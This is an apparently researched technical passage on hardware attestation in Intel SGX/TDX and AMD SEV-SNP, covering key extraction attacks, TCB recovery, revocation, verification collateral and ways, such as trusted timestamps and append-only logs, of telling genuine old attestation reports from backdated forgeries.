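Asad and colleagues advise verifiers to set a minimum for the reported TCB, the value that the signing key confirms. A host can still run firmware older than the latest release as long as it stays above the committed minimum. The newest report format also lists which fixes were active when the virtual machine started and which are active now, so a verifier can tell whether a machine has applied a particular fix or merely has recent firmware.

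AMD otherwise handles flaws much as Intel does. In 2025, for example, AMD fixed a flaw that let an administrator load malicious microcode. The fix required new microcode and, on some platforms, new SEV firmware. Owners had to update the BIOS and restart before the fix appeared in attestation reports.

NVIDIA gives each of its TEE-capable graphics processors a key and a certificate that leads back to an NVIDIA root. A verifier can ask an online NVIDIA service whether the company has revoked that certificate, and can compare the processor's firmware with reference measurements that NVIDIA has signed.

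### Revoking one machine's key

A recovery deals with a flaw in a whole line of processors. If someone has stolen the key of one machine, the chip maker can instead revoke that machine's certificate. Intel and AMD publish signed lists of revoked certificates, and a verifier with the current list will reject any report that depends on a revoked certificate. This includes genuine reports from before the theft, because revocation applies to the key rather than to individual signatures.

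A chip maker can revoke a stolen key only if it learns of the theft. Intel could revoke the keys taken in Foreshadow because the researchers who took them told Intel. Someone who steals a key to forge audit results has a strong reason to keep the theft secret, and it may leave no trace on the machine. Lauverjat, in *Another Intel SGX Security Flaw?*, wrote that users can remain confident in SGX because Intel can revoke a processor at any time. That confidence depends on Intel discovering the problem, a condition included in the same passage.

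After TEE.fail, Elod, a user of Intel's forum, asked in *How to recover trust in Intel TDX platform after leaked private PCK* what an owner should do if someone might have extracted a machine's certification key before the owner installed the machine. With a second-hand processor, this could have happened years earlier. Elod also asked whether physically inspecting the machine and then locking it away would be enough to restore trust in it. The question had 244 views and no replies.

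When Intel issues a microcode update with a new security version number (SVN), the updated machine gets a new certification key, which a thief cannot compute from the old one. If the machine is physically secured by then, the thief can't repeat the extraction, so new reports from it should be trustworthy. However, the old key still works at the old patch level until Intel revokes its certificate or verifiers stop accepting that level. The thief can use it to forge the kind of report the machine would have signed before the update.

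### Secrets fixed at the factory

According to Intel's *Platform TCB*, Intel can update most of the TCB except the processor's circuitry and its cryptographic key fuses. A fuse is a component that stores one bit and can change only once, from 0 to 1. Both Intel's and AMD's systems derive their keys from secrets stored in fuses, so if an attacker reads those secrets, no recovery can change them.

Early versions of AMD's SEV did not tie keys to firmware versions. As Shen and Qin recount, Buhren, Werling and Seifert showed in 2019 that an attacker could install old, flawed firmware, extract the chip's single signing key and forge reports for any version. Updating the firmware did not help because the key stayed the same. AMD responded by introducing the VCEK, which is tied to the firmware version, with SEV-SNP.

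In 2021, Buhren, Jacob and colleagues broke the new design using physical access to the processor. They disturbed its power supply while it was checking the signature on its firmware, which made it accept their own firmware with the highest possible SVN. At that version the chain has not yet hashed the root seed, so they obtained the seed itself. The attack worked on the first three generations of AMD's Zen processors, including EPYC Milan.

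Shen and Qin's attack, from May 2026, gets the same seed from Milan with software alone. They found that AMD had blocked software from reading the fuses that hold the seed but not from writing to them. Their program writes a 1 to one fuse, restarts the machine and checks the signing key the chip derives. If the key has changed, the fuse was 0; otherwise it was already 1. After 256 rounds they know the whole seed. The process destroys the original seed in the chip, but the attacker then has a copy.

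Shen and Qin disagree with AMD about whether the attack needs a response. The attack first exploits a flaw in how Milan loads its firmware. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* describes that part as a legacy attack, mitigated in 2021 and impossible on firmware released since. When Shen and Qin reported the second part, which extracts the seed, AMD replied that its internal expert saw no need for action because the second part depends on the first. But Shen and Qin point out that Milan's start-up code can't be changed and that an attacker can reinstall the old bootloader.

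AMD's 2021 fix relied on the versioned keys to keep an attacker with the old firmware from signing as the new firmware. Shen and Qin agree that this worked at the time, but the second part of their work removes that protection. AMD's reply may reassure an owner who runs current firmware and controls the machine, but it doesn't help a relying party, because a forger can choose which firmware to load.

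The later Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors are better protected against the first part of the attack. They also check a hash of the firmware after decrypting it, which blocks the method Shen and Qin used to run their own code on Milan. The researchers recommend that AMD add hardware write protection for the seed's fuses, but this would not protect Milan processors already in use.

### The SGX root keys

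Intel's SGX has had a similar problem. An SGX processor stores two encrypted root keys in its fuses, one for attestation and one for sealing. The key that decrypts them, called the global wrapping key, is part of the processor's circuitry. According to Lauverjat, all chips made from the same manufacturing mask share one wrapping key.

In August 2024 Mark Ermolov, a researcher at the security company Positive Technologies, announced that he had extracted both root keys from an Intel processor. The keys were still encrypted, and Intel (2024) replied that an attacker would have to break the encryption before using them. Lauverjat, whose employer Mithril Security sells products based on TEEs, concluded that nobody needed to act. He expected the wrapping key, which encrypts the root keys, to be far harder to obtain, but noted that Intel could never replace the root keys.

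On 31 March 2026 Ermolov posted that he had extracted the wrapping key too, from a Gemini Lake processor. Intel (2026) did not dispute this. The company said on 8 April that the work appeared to extend earlier research and that the tests used machines without the latest fixes or a recommended write protection. It also said that the problem affects only Gemini Lake and Gemini Lake Refresh, which are low-cost processors for personal computers, and does not affect TDX.

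Intel added the flaw to an existing advisory (Intel, 2022), describing it as the use of a default cryptographic key in the hardware and rating it medium severity. The advisory offers no mitigations beyond existing guidance, such as configuring machines properly and keeping unauthorised people away from them.

Lauverjat predicted in 2024 that if the weakness ever led to a complete compromise, Intel would revoke the affected processors. In its forum notice about the wrapping key, Intel instead reported "informational changes" to its attestation service for one of the affected models, so that the service refers to the advisory. An attacker still has to extract the encrypted root keys from each processor separately. Few auditors would run a serious audit on a Gemini Lake computer, but a verifier that accepts any genuine SGX processor will accept that one. Lauverjat also suggested blocking these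 processors at the time, and the case for doing so is much stronger now.

### Memory encryption and physical attacks

Intel and AMD can't repair the weaknesses behind TEE.fail and DDRop by changing keys, because both come from the circuits that encrypt memory. A new security version number (SVN) would give a machine a new certification key, but anyone with an interposer could extract that key too.

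Neither Intel nor AMD regards TEE.fail as a failure of its product. In its notice on TEE.fail, Intel says the research doesn't change its earlier position that physical attacks of this kind are out of scope. AMD excludes them from its threat model for SEV-SNP. Nobody should therefore expect a recovery, and no version number will distinguish machines that are safe from TEE.fail from machines that aren't.

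Asad and colleagues defend the vendors' decision to exclude physical attacks from the threat model. They argue that SEV-SNP is designed to stop hostile software, and that protecting a chip from someone who has physical possession of it would cost substantially more. Whoever houses the machine can provide that protection with guards and locks. In their view, attacks such as TEE.fail confirm that the vendors were right.

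To accept the chip makers' argument, customers must both trust and distrust the same company, because the cloud provider usually runs the hypervisor and houses the machine. This can still make sense, since far fewer employees can open a server than can log in to one, and opening it is more likely to leave evidence.

The security researchers mainly object that the attacks have become cheap and that too many people can get to the hardware. Shen and Qin add that the boundary between physical and software attacks is less clear than the vendors suggest, because some attacks on memory require only software.

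Intel also used to promise more. In his 2016 talk, Anati presented SGX as a defence against many hardware attacks as well as software ones. The security perimeter was the processor package, and the processor would detect attempts to modify memory or replay old contents. That was true of SGX before Intel changed its memory encryption, so a buyer who remembers the original promise could easily misjudge what a current server protects against.

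AMD sometimes acts on attacks that it calls out of scope, although it doesn't promise customers that it will. Its firmware now checks for duplicate memory addresses at start-up, which Asad and colleagues describe as a direct response to BadRAM, an attack that makes a memory module report twice its real size. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes another attack that requires physical access and falls outside the threat model. AMD released fixes for it in December 2025, and a bit in the attestation report shows whether a machine has them.

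The exclusion of physical attacks is reasonable for a company that wants to keep its data from a large cloud provider, because the provider guards its machines and has a reputation to protect. It is much less reasonable for attested audit results, because a forger can attack its own processor in private.

### What a new report shows about an old one

A perfect recovery ends the exposure window, the period in which someone could have attacked the machine, but even then it doesn't show whether anyone did.

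Intel's rule about old microcode accounts for part of this problem. Until the next restart or EUPDATESVN, SGX attestation reflects the oldest microcode that has run any enclave, because an early compromise could affect everything after it. A restart with new microcode removes the old version from the machine's reports. AMD's launch TCB similarly goes back only to the start of the virtual machine.

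If the regulator in the payments case asks for reassurance in March 2026, the company can install recovery 21 and send a fresh report. The report will show the new TDX module, but it can't show whether somebody extracted the server's certification key in August 2025 or whether the audit query ever ran on the payment logs. A company that had forged the original finding could send the same report.

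On AMD's system, a flaw found later can also put old reports in doubt. Each firmware version can compute the keys of every earlier version, so someone who breaks a machine's newest firmware in 2028 could sign a report that appears to come from the firmware the machine ran in 2025. The signature would be valid, and the version in the report would match what the machine was running at the time of the supposed audit.

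## What happens when an old report is checked again?

An attestation report stays the same after the hardware signs it, but the result of checking it can change. A verifier compares the report with the vendor's version tables and other verification collateral, which the vendor keeps updating. The regulator in the payments case could check the same file with the same software in 2025 and again in 2027 and get different results, even if nobody had learned anything new about the server.

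### How a check works

The steps below follow Intel's documentation for the online service that distributes collateral, and the manual that Intel (2025) publishes for its verification library. For a TDX report, the verifier does the following:

1. It checks the signature on the report and follows the certificates from the platform's certification key up to Intel's root. The report includes these certificates.
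2. It looks for the certificates on two revocation lists, one for Intel's intermediate authorities and one for individual platforms.
3. It compares the quoting enclave that signed the report with Intel's description of the genuine one.
4. It reads the processor model from the platform's certificate and selects Intel's version table for that model.
5. It compares the platform's security version numbers (SVNs) with the table and finds the TCB status, the verdict on the platform's patch level.

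Each row of the table is a patch level, with the newest at the top. The verifier works downwards and stops at the first row whose minimum versions the platform meets:

```
status = status of the first row r where v(i) >= r(i) for every component i
```

Here v(i) is the platform's SVN for component i, and r(i) is the minimum in row r. A TDX row can hold 33 minimums: 16 for components that SGX also uses, one for the enclave that certifies attestation keys, and 16 for TDX. Some TDX modules also go through a separate check against their own list. If no row matches, Intel doesn't support the patch level.

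Intel's documentation includes a sample SGX table with two rows whose requirements differ only in the version of the certifying enclave. The top row requires version 11 or later and has the status UpToDate, while the second requires version 5 or later and has the status OutOfDate. A platform at version 8 meets only the second row's requirement, so its status is OutOfDate. Before Intel added the top row, the second row was presumably marked UpToDate, and a report from that platform would have passed.

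The hardware and Intel's certificate fixed the values of v(i) when the server made the report. Only the collateral can change afterwards.

### What each status means

Intel uses seven statuses for a platform:

| Status | Meaning | What Intel's library does |
|---|---|---|
| UpToDate | The platform has every fix that attestation currently enforces | Passes it |
| SWHardeningNeeded | Fully patched, but the attested program may need its own defence against a known flaw | Leaves the decision to the verifier |
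| ConfigurationNeeded | Fully patched, but a hardware setting may expose the program | Leaves the decision to the verifier |
| ConfigurationAndSWHardeningNeeded | Both of these problems | Leaves the decision to the verifier |
| OutOfDate | At least one enforced fix is missing | Leaves the decision to the verifier |
| OutOfDateConfigurationNeeded | A fix is missing, and a setting may also need changing | Leaves the decision to the verifier |
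| Revoked | Intel considers the platform untrustworthy | Rejects it |

Hyper-threading, which lets two programs share one processor core, is a typical cause of ConfigurationNeeded. With SWHardeningNeeded, an auditor has to read the audit program's source code because the collateral, as Intel notes, can't show whether the program has the necessary defences.

In the certification service's documentation, the UpToDate status takes into account only advisories whose fixes attestation enforces, and Intel enforces a fix only where attestation can detect whether a platform has it. A flaw without a fix therefore can't lower the status. One Intel guide describes UpToDate more broadly, as meaning that no known security advisories apply, which is easy to misread as meaning that the platform has no known flaws.

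OutOfDate means that the report's signature is valid and the platform is genuine, but the platform lacks a fix. According to Intel's documentation, a relying party may still accept such a platform, for instance when the missing fixes concern only very minor flaws.

### Early and standard tables

Intel releases a new table on the "early" track on the day of disclosure and on the "standard" track, which is the default, 12 months later.

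The gap used to be much shorter. Intel (2023) put it at six to eight weeks. Beekman (2025) writes in *Act now* that it grew to as much as six months for a recovery in March 2024 and to twelve months for the one in November 2024. Beekman works at Fortanix, which sells confidential computing products and raised the problem with Intel in September 2024.

Fortanix was concerned that several tables were valid at once. Collateral commonly expires after 30 days, but Intel has to keep reissuing an old table for as long as it is on the standard track, so expiry doesn't remove the table from use. A host that passed collateral on to its customers could give them the oldest valid table and leave a year's fixes uninstalled. The customers would see Intel's signature, a current date and the status UpToDate.

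Every table has an evaluation number, which matches Intel's count of recoveries. Until April 2025, a verifier holding table 17 couldn't tell from Intel's signed data whether table 18 existed. Intel then began publishing a signed list of the numbers and the date of each recovery, so a verifier can now check whether its table is recent enough. *Intel® Provisioning Certification Service (PCS) Changes* also announced an option to request a table by number, for users whose machines are between the two tracks.

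The option covers only tables from the current standard number up to the current early number. The service returns the error "410 Gone" for any older table.

### The payments report, date by date

On the day of the audit, the payments server had every fix it needed up to recovery 19 but lacked those from recovery 20. Combining this with the release dates in an older and a newer version of Intel's recovery schedule (Intel's for recovery 18 and Intel's for 19 to 21) gives the following verdicts, assuming that the server's settings were in order:

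| Date of check | Standard table | Verdict by default | Early table | Verdict on the early track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025, day of the audit | 17 | UpToDate | 20 | OutOfDate |
| 29 October 2025, day after TEE.fail | 17 | UpToDate | 20 | OutOfDate |
| 1 December 2025 | 18 | UpToDate | 20 | OutOfDate |
| 1 June 2026 | 19 | UpToDate | 21 | OutOfDate |
| 1 September 2026 | 20 | OutOfDate | 21 or later | OutOfDate |

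By default, checking the report should return UpToDate until 12 August 2026, when Intel is scheduled to move table 20 to the standard track, and OutOfDate after that. Intel aims to make such changes at about 11 p.m. Pacific time, so in Europe the result would change on the morning of 13 August.

On the early track, the report was already OutOfDate when the server signed it. The auditor could have received this verdict without asking for the early track, because Intel's hosted verification service, Trust Authority, applies each new recovery as soon as Intel publishes it. On the day of the audit, Trust Authority should have returned OutOfDate, while a verifier using Intel's default table got UpToDate. Both verdicts would have been correct, so a filed verdict means little without the evaluation number of the table used to reach it.

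TEE.fail changes neither column. Anyone with the right equipment and skill could now forge this kind of report, but Intel treats such attacks as out of scope, and no recovery followed. A regulator who rechecked the file the day after the disclosure would have seen the same result as before.

The verdict does change in August 2026, without any news about the server, because of a set of fixes that are already a year old. One of them, described in an Intel advisory, repairs a flaw in the TDX module that Intel rates as medium severity. Exploiting that flaw takes a complex attack by a privileged user. The default verdict therefore reflects this flaw a year late and never reflects the cheap forgery.

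A verdict can also get worse without any flaw. According to Intel, a processor that has passed the end of its servicing lifetime loses every positive status at the next recovery. If verifiers check old reports only against current tables, every report will eventually end up without a positive status.

### Valid when issued and valid now

A relying party can ask whether an old report is valid now, meaning it passes a check against today's collateral, and whether it was valid when issued, meaning it would have passed against the collateral from the day of the audit. Both questions matter for a finding about past payments.

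Someone has to save the collateral to make the second check possible. Table 17, the default on the day of the payments audit, was due to leave Intel's service on 12 November 2025, ten weeks later. An archive for the payments audit should contain:

- the attestation report, which includes the platform's certificates
- the finding, the query text and the log digest, from which anyone can recompute the hash in the report
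- both revocation lists
- the version table, and Intel's description of the genuine quoting enclave
- the certificates for the keys with which Intel signed these files
- Intel's signed list of evaluation numbers, to show which tables existed at the time
- the verdict, with the date, the track and the version of the verification software

Saving the collateral at the time of the audit takes little work. Intel's library has a function that downloads the collateral for a given report, though the list of evaluation numbers has to be downloaded separately. Saving both the standard and the early table would be sensible, since a later reader may not accept the auditor's choice between them.

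Intel's library can use such an archive, because the caller may supply its own collateral and sets the date used to test for expiry. In 2030 the regulator could load the files from 2025, enter 1 September 2025 as the date and repeat the original check. If the regulator entered the current date instead, the library would report that the collateral had expired, but this alone wouldn't make the check fail. Intel advises callers who want strict compliance with its latest policy to use a trusted current time and accept only unexpired collateral, so neither check would strictly comply.

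The library accepts whatever date the caller enters, so a successful check doesn't prove that the report existed on that date. The archived collateral shows only which versions Intel considered current in September 2025. Someone who stole the server's key in 2027 could sign a new report at the November 2024 patch level, check it against the archived files and get UpToDate. Only independent evidence of the report's age, such as a trusted timestamp, can rule this out.

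An old revocation list can also miss a key theft that was discovered later. Suppose Intel learns in 2027 that somebody extracted the payments server's key before the audit, and revokes its certificate. A check against the 2025 list would still succeed, while a current list would show the revocation, so the regulator should run both checks. The caller supplies the revocation lists and the version table separately, so it should also be possible to combine the 2025 table with the 2027 lists.

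For an old report, knowing whether the server had the fix for a particular flaw is often more useful than knowing its overall status. Intel's manual describes a way to find out, which works only for flaws that have a fix. The library returns a date for the platform's patch level, and the verifier compares it with the advisory's publication date. If the patch level's date is later, the platform has the fix. If the dates are the same, the manual describes the platform as patched in one passage and as possibly vulnerable in another.

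### When Intel's data or software is wrong

Verification can also give a wrong answer because of a mistake by Intel, and an archive helps with some mistakes more than others.

The mistake in recovery 19 was in the signed tables, which required an unnecessary BIOS update. Scott_R_Intel says that Intel planned to correct the entries for three processor families, including the Ice Lake server chips, on 8 August, and that others would follow. Verifiers on the standard track were not affected because they were still using an older table.

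A copy of table 19 archived in June 2025 has Intel's genuine signature but contains a wrong requirement, so repeating the check with that copy will repeat the error. The evaluation number can't be used to identify the faulty version, because the corrected table presumably kept the number 19, and table 20 did not exist until 12 August. An archive therefore needs the table itself and its issue date as well as the number.

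Checking a report from that period against the corrected table may not fix its result. Scott_R_Intel told operators to obtain new platform certificates as well as new tables. A report from June contains the old certificate, and the verifier takes most of the version numbers from that certificate. If it understates the machine's patch level, the report could still get OutOfDate, and only a new report would correct the result.

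The other error was in the verification library, which left advisories about the TDX module off the list that explains a verdict. In Intel's example for recovery 18, the list had five entries instead of seven. For recovery 20, the list could be missing up to three advisories, including the one on the medium-severity flaw described above.

Intel couldn't replace the library quickly, so it changed the tables to compensate. As Intel explained, the result depended on what was out of date:

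| TDX module | Rest of the platform | List without the workaround | List with the workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to date | Up to date | Correct | Correct |
| Out of date | Up to date | Advisories missing | Advisories missing |
| Up to date | Out of date | Correct | Some advisories repeated |
| Out of date | Out of date | Advisories missing | Correct |

The payments server had neither the new BIOS nor the new TDX module, so its list on the early track should have been complete once the workaround was in place. A company that had installed the BIOS but not the module would have received an incomplete list.

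Those gaps matter to a relying party that ignores the overall status and rejects only reports with certain advisories. Intel's guide to Trust Authority includes a sample policy that does this. With the faulty library, such a policy could accept a machine with the flaw it was meant to exclude, because the advisory was missing from the library's list.

Intel (2026) issued a security advisory in August for what appears to be the same fault, which it rated as medium severity. The advisory covers library versions 1.14 to 1.23, and version 1.24 contains the fix. Because the tables held the right information all along, an auditor can get the missing advisories by running the new version on the old files, but only if they saved the collateral and not just the library's output.

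### Imamura's rule for reissuing certificates

Under Imamura's proposed rule, when a flaw leads to a TCB recovery, the vendor revokes the affected version through new collateral. A certificate issued under that version then fails verification, and its owner has to repeat the audit on a recovered platform to get a new one.

The rule's advantages are that nobody has to investigate whether an attack took place and that two verifiers with the same table will reach the same conclusion. Repeating the audit is also a sound remedy where it is possible. The old certificate contains the digest of the audited source code, so a verifier can confirm that the new audit covered the same code, and the new result doesn't depend on whether the old hardware was compromised. Repeating a syntax check on a file that the owner still has takes almost no effort.

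To apply the rule to Intel's system, the verifier must also decide whether an OutOfDate report counts as a failure, which Imamura doesn't discuss. A recovery normally makes older platforms OutOfDate, and Intel reserves Revoked for platforms it considers untrustworthy. The library leaves the handling of OutOfDate reports to the verifier. If the verifier counts them as failures, its choice of track determines when the certificate fails. On the default track, the payments result would have stood until August 2026. On the early track, it would have failed on the day of the audit, when the auditor could still have asked the company to patch the server and run the query again.

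A more serious problem is that the rule takes effect only after a recovery. TEE.fail led to none, so every certificate that someone could have forged with it remains valid under the rule. Repeating the audit wouldn't help, since Intel has no recovered version of the hardware to repeat it on. Imamura takes TEE.fail seriously and recommends that a neutral third party, such as a cloud provider, host the audit machines. That protects an honest audit from tampering by the host, but it exposes a report forged elsewhere only if the verifier knows which processors the host owns.

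The rule also rejects results that nobody tampered with. Under the default tables, the payments finding fails in August 2026 because the server received a set of patches twenty days late, whether or not anyone exploited the flaws. A result from a processor that Intel no longer services fails even without a flaw. In the summer of 2025, owners of correctly patched Ice Lake servers whose verifiers used the early track would have had to repeat their audits because of Intel's mistake in table 19.

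A false rejection does little harm when the audit is easy to repeat, as it often is with source code. But a company may have deleted its payment logs by the time the verdict changes. If the regulator then applied the rule strictly, it would throw out a finding that is probably true and that nobody can reproduce. It would still accept a report forged with TEE.fail at a newer patch level.

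## Can a genuine old report be told from a forged one?

A well-forged report passes every check, so telling it from a genuine one requires outside evidence. Such evidence can show that the report existed by a certain date, and if nobody could have forged it by then, it is genuine. An auditor can easily establish a report's date if they do so at the time, but finding out when forgery first became possible is much harder.

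### Backdating

Suppose a court asks the payments company in 2027 for an attested audit from September 2025, and the company never ran one. The company extracts its server's certification key with TEE.fail and forges a report. It fills in the version numbers of the November 2024 patch level, which Intel's default table rated UpToDate in September 2025, and attaches the certificates that Intel issued for the server at that level. It enters a clean finding and the digest of whatever log it chooses to present.

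Backdating is possible because no field in a TDX report gives the time of signing, so a signature made in 2027 looks just like one made in 2025. The certificates have dates, but these show when Intel issued them, not when someone used the key. With DDRop, the company could backdate a report without stealing a key, as long as its server still ran the old versions.

### Trusted timestamps

A trusted timestamp is proof from an independent party that a document existed by a certain time. Adams, Cain and colleagues (2001), in *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)*, describe a common way to get one. The auditor hashes the attestation report and sends only the digest to a time-stamping authority, which returns a signed token:

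```
token = Sign_TSA( H(report), time, serial number )
```

The authority never sees the report, so the method suits confidential audits. Adams and colleagues advise getting the token within minutes or hours of the signature.

The timestamp token has to cover the whole report, including the hardware's signature. If the auditor timestamps only the finding, the token shows only that the finding existed by that date, and the company could still forge the signed report two years later.

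A token gives the latest date the report could have been made. It doesn't prove that the signer was honest or that nobody else had the key. An auditor who also wants an earliest date can choose a random number on the day of the audit and have the audit program include it in the report data. The payments program didn't do this.

Adams and colleagues also give the rule that if an issuer revokes a certificate, signatures timestamped before the revocation remain valid. The rule works when revocation follows soon after a theft. They note that a policy can give signers time to report a theft, in which case a signature may remain uncertain until that time has passed. The owner of a processor, however, may never notice that its key was stolen, or may be the person who stole it.

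TEE.fail shows how the rule can fail. The researchers set up a bot that produced fake quotes signed with a genuine attestation key, and Intel updated its revocation lists in response. Verifiers with a list downloaded after 2 p.m. Pacific time on 9 November 2025 should reject the bot's quotes. But the attack had been public since 28 October, so a fake quote timestamped on 1 November would pass as genuine under the rule unless Intel dated the revocation back to the theft of the key. Intel also warned that the bot's sample verification tool would keep accepting the fake quotes because it used a stored copy of the old list.

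A time-stamping authority's key can also be stolen. The thief can then issue tokens for any past date, so Adams and colleagues suggest getting tokens from two authorities or relying on the authority's own record of the tokens it has issued.

### Records that last for decades

A token's signature gets weaker as certificates expire and researchers find faults in old algorithms. *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)* (Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch, 2007) deals with signed data that an archive may have to keep for 30 years or more. Before the old timestamp becomes unreliable, the archive gets a new one that covers both the data and the old timestamp. The new timestamp proves that the old one existed while it was still reliable.

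An archive can cover many reports with one timestamp by arranging their digests in a hash tree. With four reports, and leaving out details of ordering, the tree is

```
h12  = H( h1 || h2 )
h34  = H( h3 || h4 )
root = H( h12 || h34 )
```

where h1 to h4 are the digests of the reports and || means joining two values. The archive timestamps only the root. To prove that the first report was in the tree, it needs h2 and h34 but not the other reports, so it can delete those without weakening the proof. For a thousand reports, each proof needs about ten digests.

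Gondrom and colleagues' format has a place for certificates and revocation lists, but the timestamps don't protect them there. An auditor should therefore put Intel's verification collateral among the timestamped files. Renewal also can't prove that a report existed before its first timestamp. If the first timestamp is from 2027, renewing it in 2035 doesn't prove that the report existed in 2025.

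### Public logs

An append-only log is a list that people can add entries to, but nobody can delete or reorder existing entries. *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes a general design for such logs of signed statements. The log service checks the issuer's signature, adds the statement, records the time and returns a receipt, which is a signed proof that the statement is in the log. If the statement is confidential, the issuer can register a digest of it instead. Schnabl and colleagues' benchmark system already puts its audit reports in such a log.

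A log makes backdating harder than a simple timestamp does, even for someone who has stolen the operator's key, because each entry has a position as well as a date. To insert a report into September 2025, the thief would have to change a sequence that other people may have copied in 2026, and the inserted entry would be missing from their copies. This protection works only if someone independent kept a copy.

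Because the log is public, outsiders can also see if a company registers two conflicting reports about the same audit. But Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency makes dishonest issuers accountable without stopping them. A report forged and registered on 1 September 2025 would get the same kind of receipt as a genuine one.

### The payments report with and without a timestamp

The auditor's own records date the payments report to 1 September 2025. Whether those records are enough depends on who needs to verify the date. If the regulator logged the report when it arrived, its staff can rely on that log. A court might want evidence from someone with no stake in the case. The table shows what a forger would have needed, depending on the earliest date such evidence supports.

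| Earliest independent proof of the report | To forge it with TEE.fail | To forge it with DDRop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September 2025 | The attack, eight weeks before it became public | The attack, a year before it became public |
| 1 December 2025 | The published attack and under $1,000 in equipment | The attack, nine months before it became public |
| 1 December 2026 | The published attack and under $1,000 in equipment | The published attack and $159 in parts |

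A timestamp from the day of the audit rules out forgery by anyone who learned of either attack from its publication, which is probably almost everyone who could have forged the report. It doesn't rule out forgery by someone who discovered one of the attacks independently or heard of it before the public did. A timestamp from December 2025 rules out much less, because by then the company could have followed the TEE.fail researchers' instructions.

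### When the exposure window opens

The exposure window begins when a flaw becomes exploitable, which is usually long before the disclosure date.

The Downfall flaw let one program on an Intel processor read another's data, and it also affected SGX. Moghimi (2023), in *Downfall*, puts users' exposure at nine years or more, because the affected processors had been on sale since 2014. Moghimi reported the flaw to Intel on 24 August 2022, and it remained under embargo until August 2023. An end-to-end attack that stole encryption keys from another program took two weeks to develop, so anyone who had found the flaw earlier could have exploited it quickly.

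The embargo gives a date by which at least one outsider knew of the flaw. An audit result from the spring of 2023, for example, dates from when Moghimi and Intel knew of Downfall but the public didn't. Nobody can say whether someone else had already found it in 2019.

Someone can also steal a key before the audited machine enters service, which was Elod's worry on Intel's forum. Guards at the data centre cannot prevent this.

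The patch level in the report somewhat narrows the period in which a forger could have extracted the key. A processor provides keys only for its current patch level and earlier ones, so nobody could have extracted the key for the November 2024 level before those fixes existed. This assumes that the fixes changed the certification key, as the new BIOS probably did. A timestamp from 1 September 2025 would mean that anyone who forged the payments report with a TEE.fail key extracted that key in the preceding ten months or so. The start of that period is approximate because some server makers release fixes before disclosure, as *How Stuff Gets eXposed* reports. The argument doesn't apply to DDRop, which needs no key.

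### Secret Network

Secret Network is a blockchain that processes encrypted transactions inside SGX enclaves. Every node's enclave holds a copy of the same master secret, the consensus seed, which can decrypt all private transactions since the chain began. *How Stuff Gets eXposed* reported in 2022 that a flaw called AepicLeak exposed this seed. The same flaw exposed the keys that sign SGX attestations, so the timing of the exposure matters for audit results too.

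| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 5 December 2021 | The discoverers report AepicLeak to Intel |
| 9 August 2022 | AepicLeak becomes public |
| 1 October 2022 | The researchers confirm that it works against Secret Network and alert the developers |
| 4 October 2022 | Secret Network stops accepting new nodes |
| 29 November 2022 | Intel's attestation service starts rejecting some unpatched machines |
| January 2023 | Expected date for popular servers and desktop computers |

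Intel had planned to enforce the fix on 7 March 2023, seven months after disclosure. Even on the faster schedule, machines known to be vulnerable kept passing attestation for sixteen weeks, and popular models for about five months. The attack code was publicly available. Intel allowed the delay to give manufacturers time to distribute the fix. The researchers found that, across six common SGX flaws, computer makers took almost two months on average to release a BIOS update.

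The researchers tested the attack by buying a vulnerable computer and registering it as a node, following the network's ordinary instructions. The computer then held an encrypted copy of the seed. They extracted the seed and proved it by signing a message with a key derived from it.

The researchers could not say whether anybody had extracted the seed before them. An attacker had to register a vulnerable machine by 4 October 2022, which took no special skill, but could extract the seed from the stored encrypted copy at any later time, offline. Some ordinary node operators may have such a copy without realising it. Secret Network's developers estimated from registration records that 4% of nodes had been potentially vulnerable. But that estimate would miss an attacker who used an existing safe node to prepare the encrypted copy for a vulnerable machine, because this required no registration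 on the blockchain.

A company could put an unpatched server in storage, extract its old signing key years later, once good tools are available, and sign a report for an audit that never took place. The server's patching history wouldn't expose the forgery if the patch level was normal for the report's supposed date, but a timestamp would.

### Traces of an attack

Software attacks leave little for an investigator to find. According to Moghimi, Downfall looks mostly like ordinary software while it runs, and antivirus programs cannot detect it. In theory, an investigator could look for unusual patterns in the processor's performance counters, but this would help with a past audit only if the host had recorded those counters at the time. The host may also be the party suspected of forging the report.

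A physical attack may leave a record of who entered the building. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay from someone at the blockchain company Ritual, argues that an interposer attack in a large provider's data centre would be hard to keep secret. The attacker has to get equipment past armed guards and biometric checks, install it on a live server and retrieve the data, and several people may know. According to the essay, legal compulsion is much easier to keep secret. In the United States, a national security letter can force a provider to hand over records and forbid it to tell the customer.

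Entry records don't help against a forger who did the work at home. If the company owned the server, its own staff controlled both physical access and those records.

Inspecting the hardware can reveal an interposer that is still installed. But an attacker could presumably remove the DDRop board as quickly as they installed it, so a clean inspection in 2027 shows very little about 2025. If the attacker tampered with the server during shipping, one of the routes that De Meulemeester and colleagues list, the data centre's visitor log would contain nothing suspicious.

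DDRop also avoids leaving an error record. The board introduces an error into a write command so that the memory module rejects it, then blocks the signal that would alert the processor to the failure. TEE.fail may leave slightly more evidence because it requires slower memory. A server's start-up records might show the reduced speed, but those records belong to the host too.

The lack of traces is therefore weak evidence that a result from the company's own server is genuine. It is stronger evidence if the server is in a guarded data centre run by someone else and the auditor can show that the report came from that server.

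### Tracing a report to a processor

Older SGX reports were designed to hide which processor signed them. They used Intel's Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a group signature scheme in which each processor has its own private key, but a single public key verifies signatures from the whole group. Intel lists increased privacy protection as a feature of EPID, which was meant to prevent services from tracking people by their computers.

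The anonymity of EPID signatures is a disadvantage for an auditor. A report forged with a key from an old laptop looks as if it could have come from any processor in the laptop's group. Even if the auditor knows which server should have run the audit, the signature can't confirm that this server ran it.

Intel discontinued its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025, so nobody can submit an old EPID report to it anymore. But the service signed and dated its verdicts. An auditor who kept a verdict therefore has evidence from Intel that the report existed by that date.

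The newer scheme, which SGX and TDX servers use, gives every platform its own certificate, and the report includes it. A stolen key therefore compromises only one processor's identity, as Keysight notes. If the auditor recorded the payments server's certificate on the day of the audit, a report signed with a key from any other processor would not match it. To forge a matching report, the company would have had to attack that particular server.

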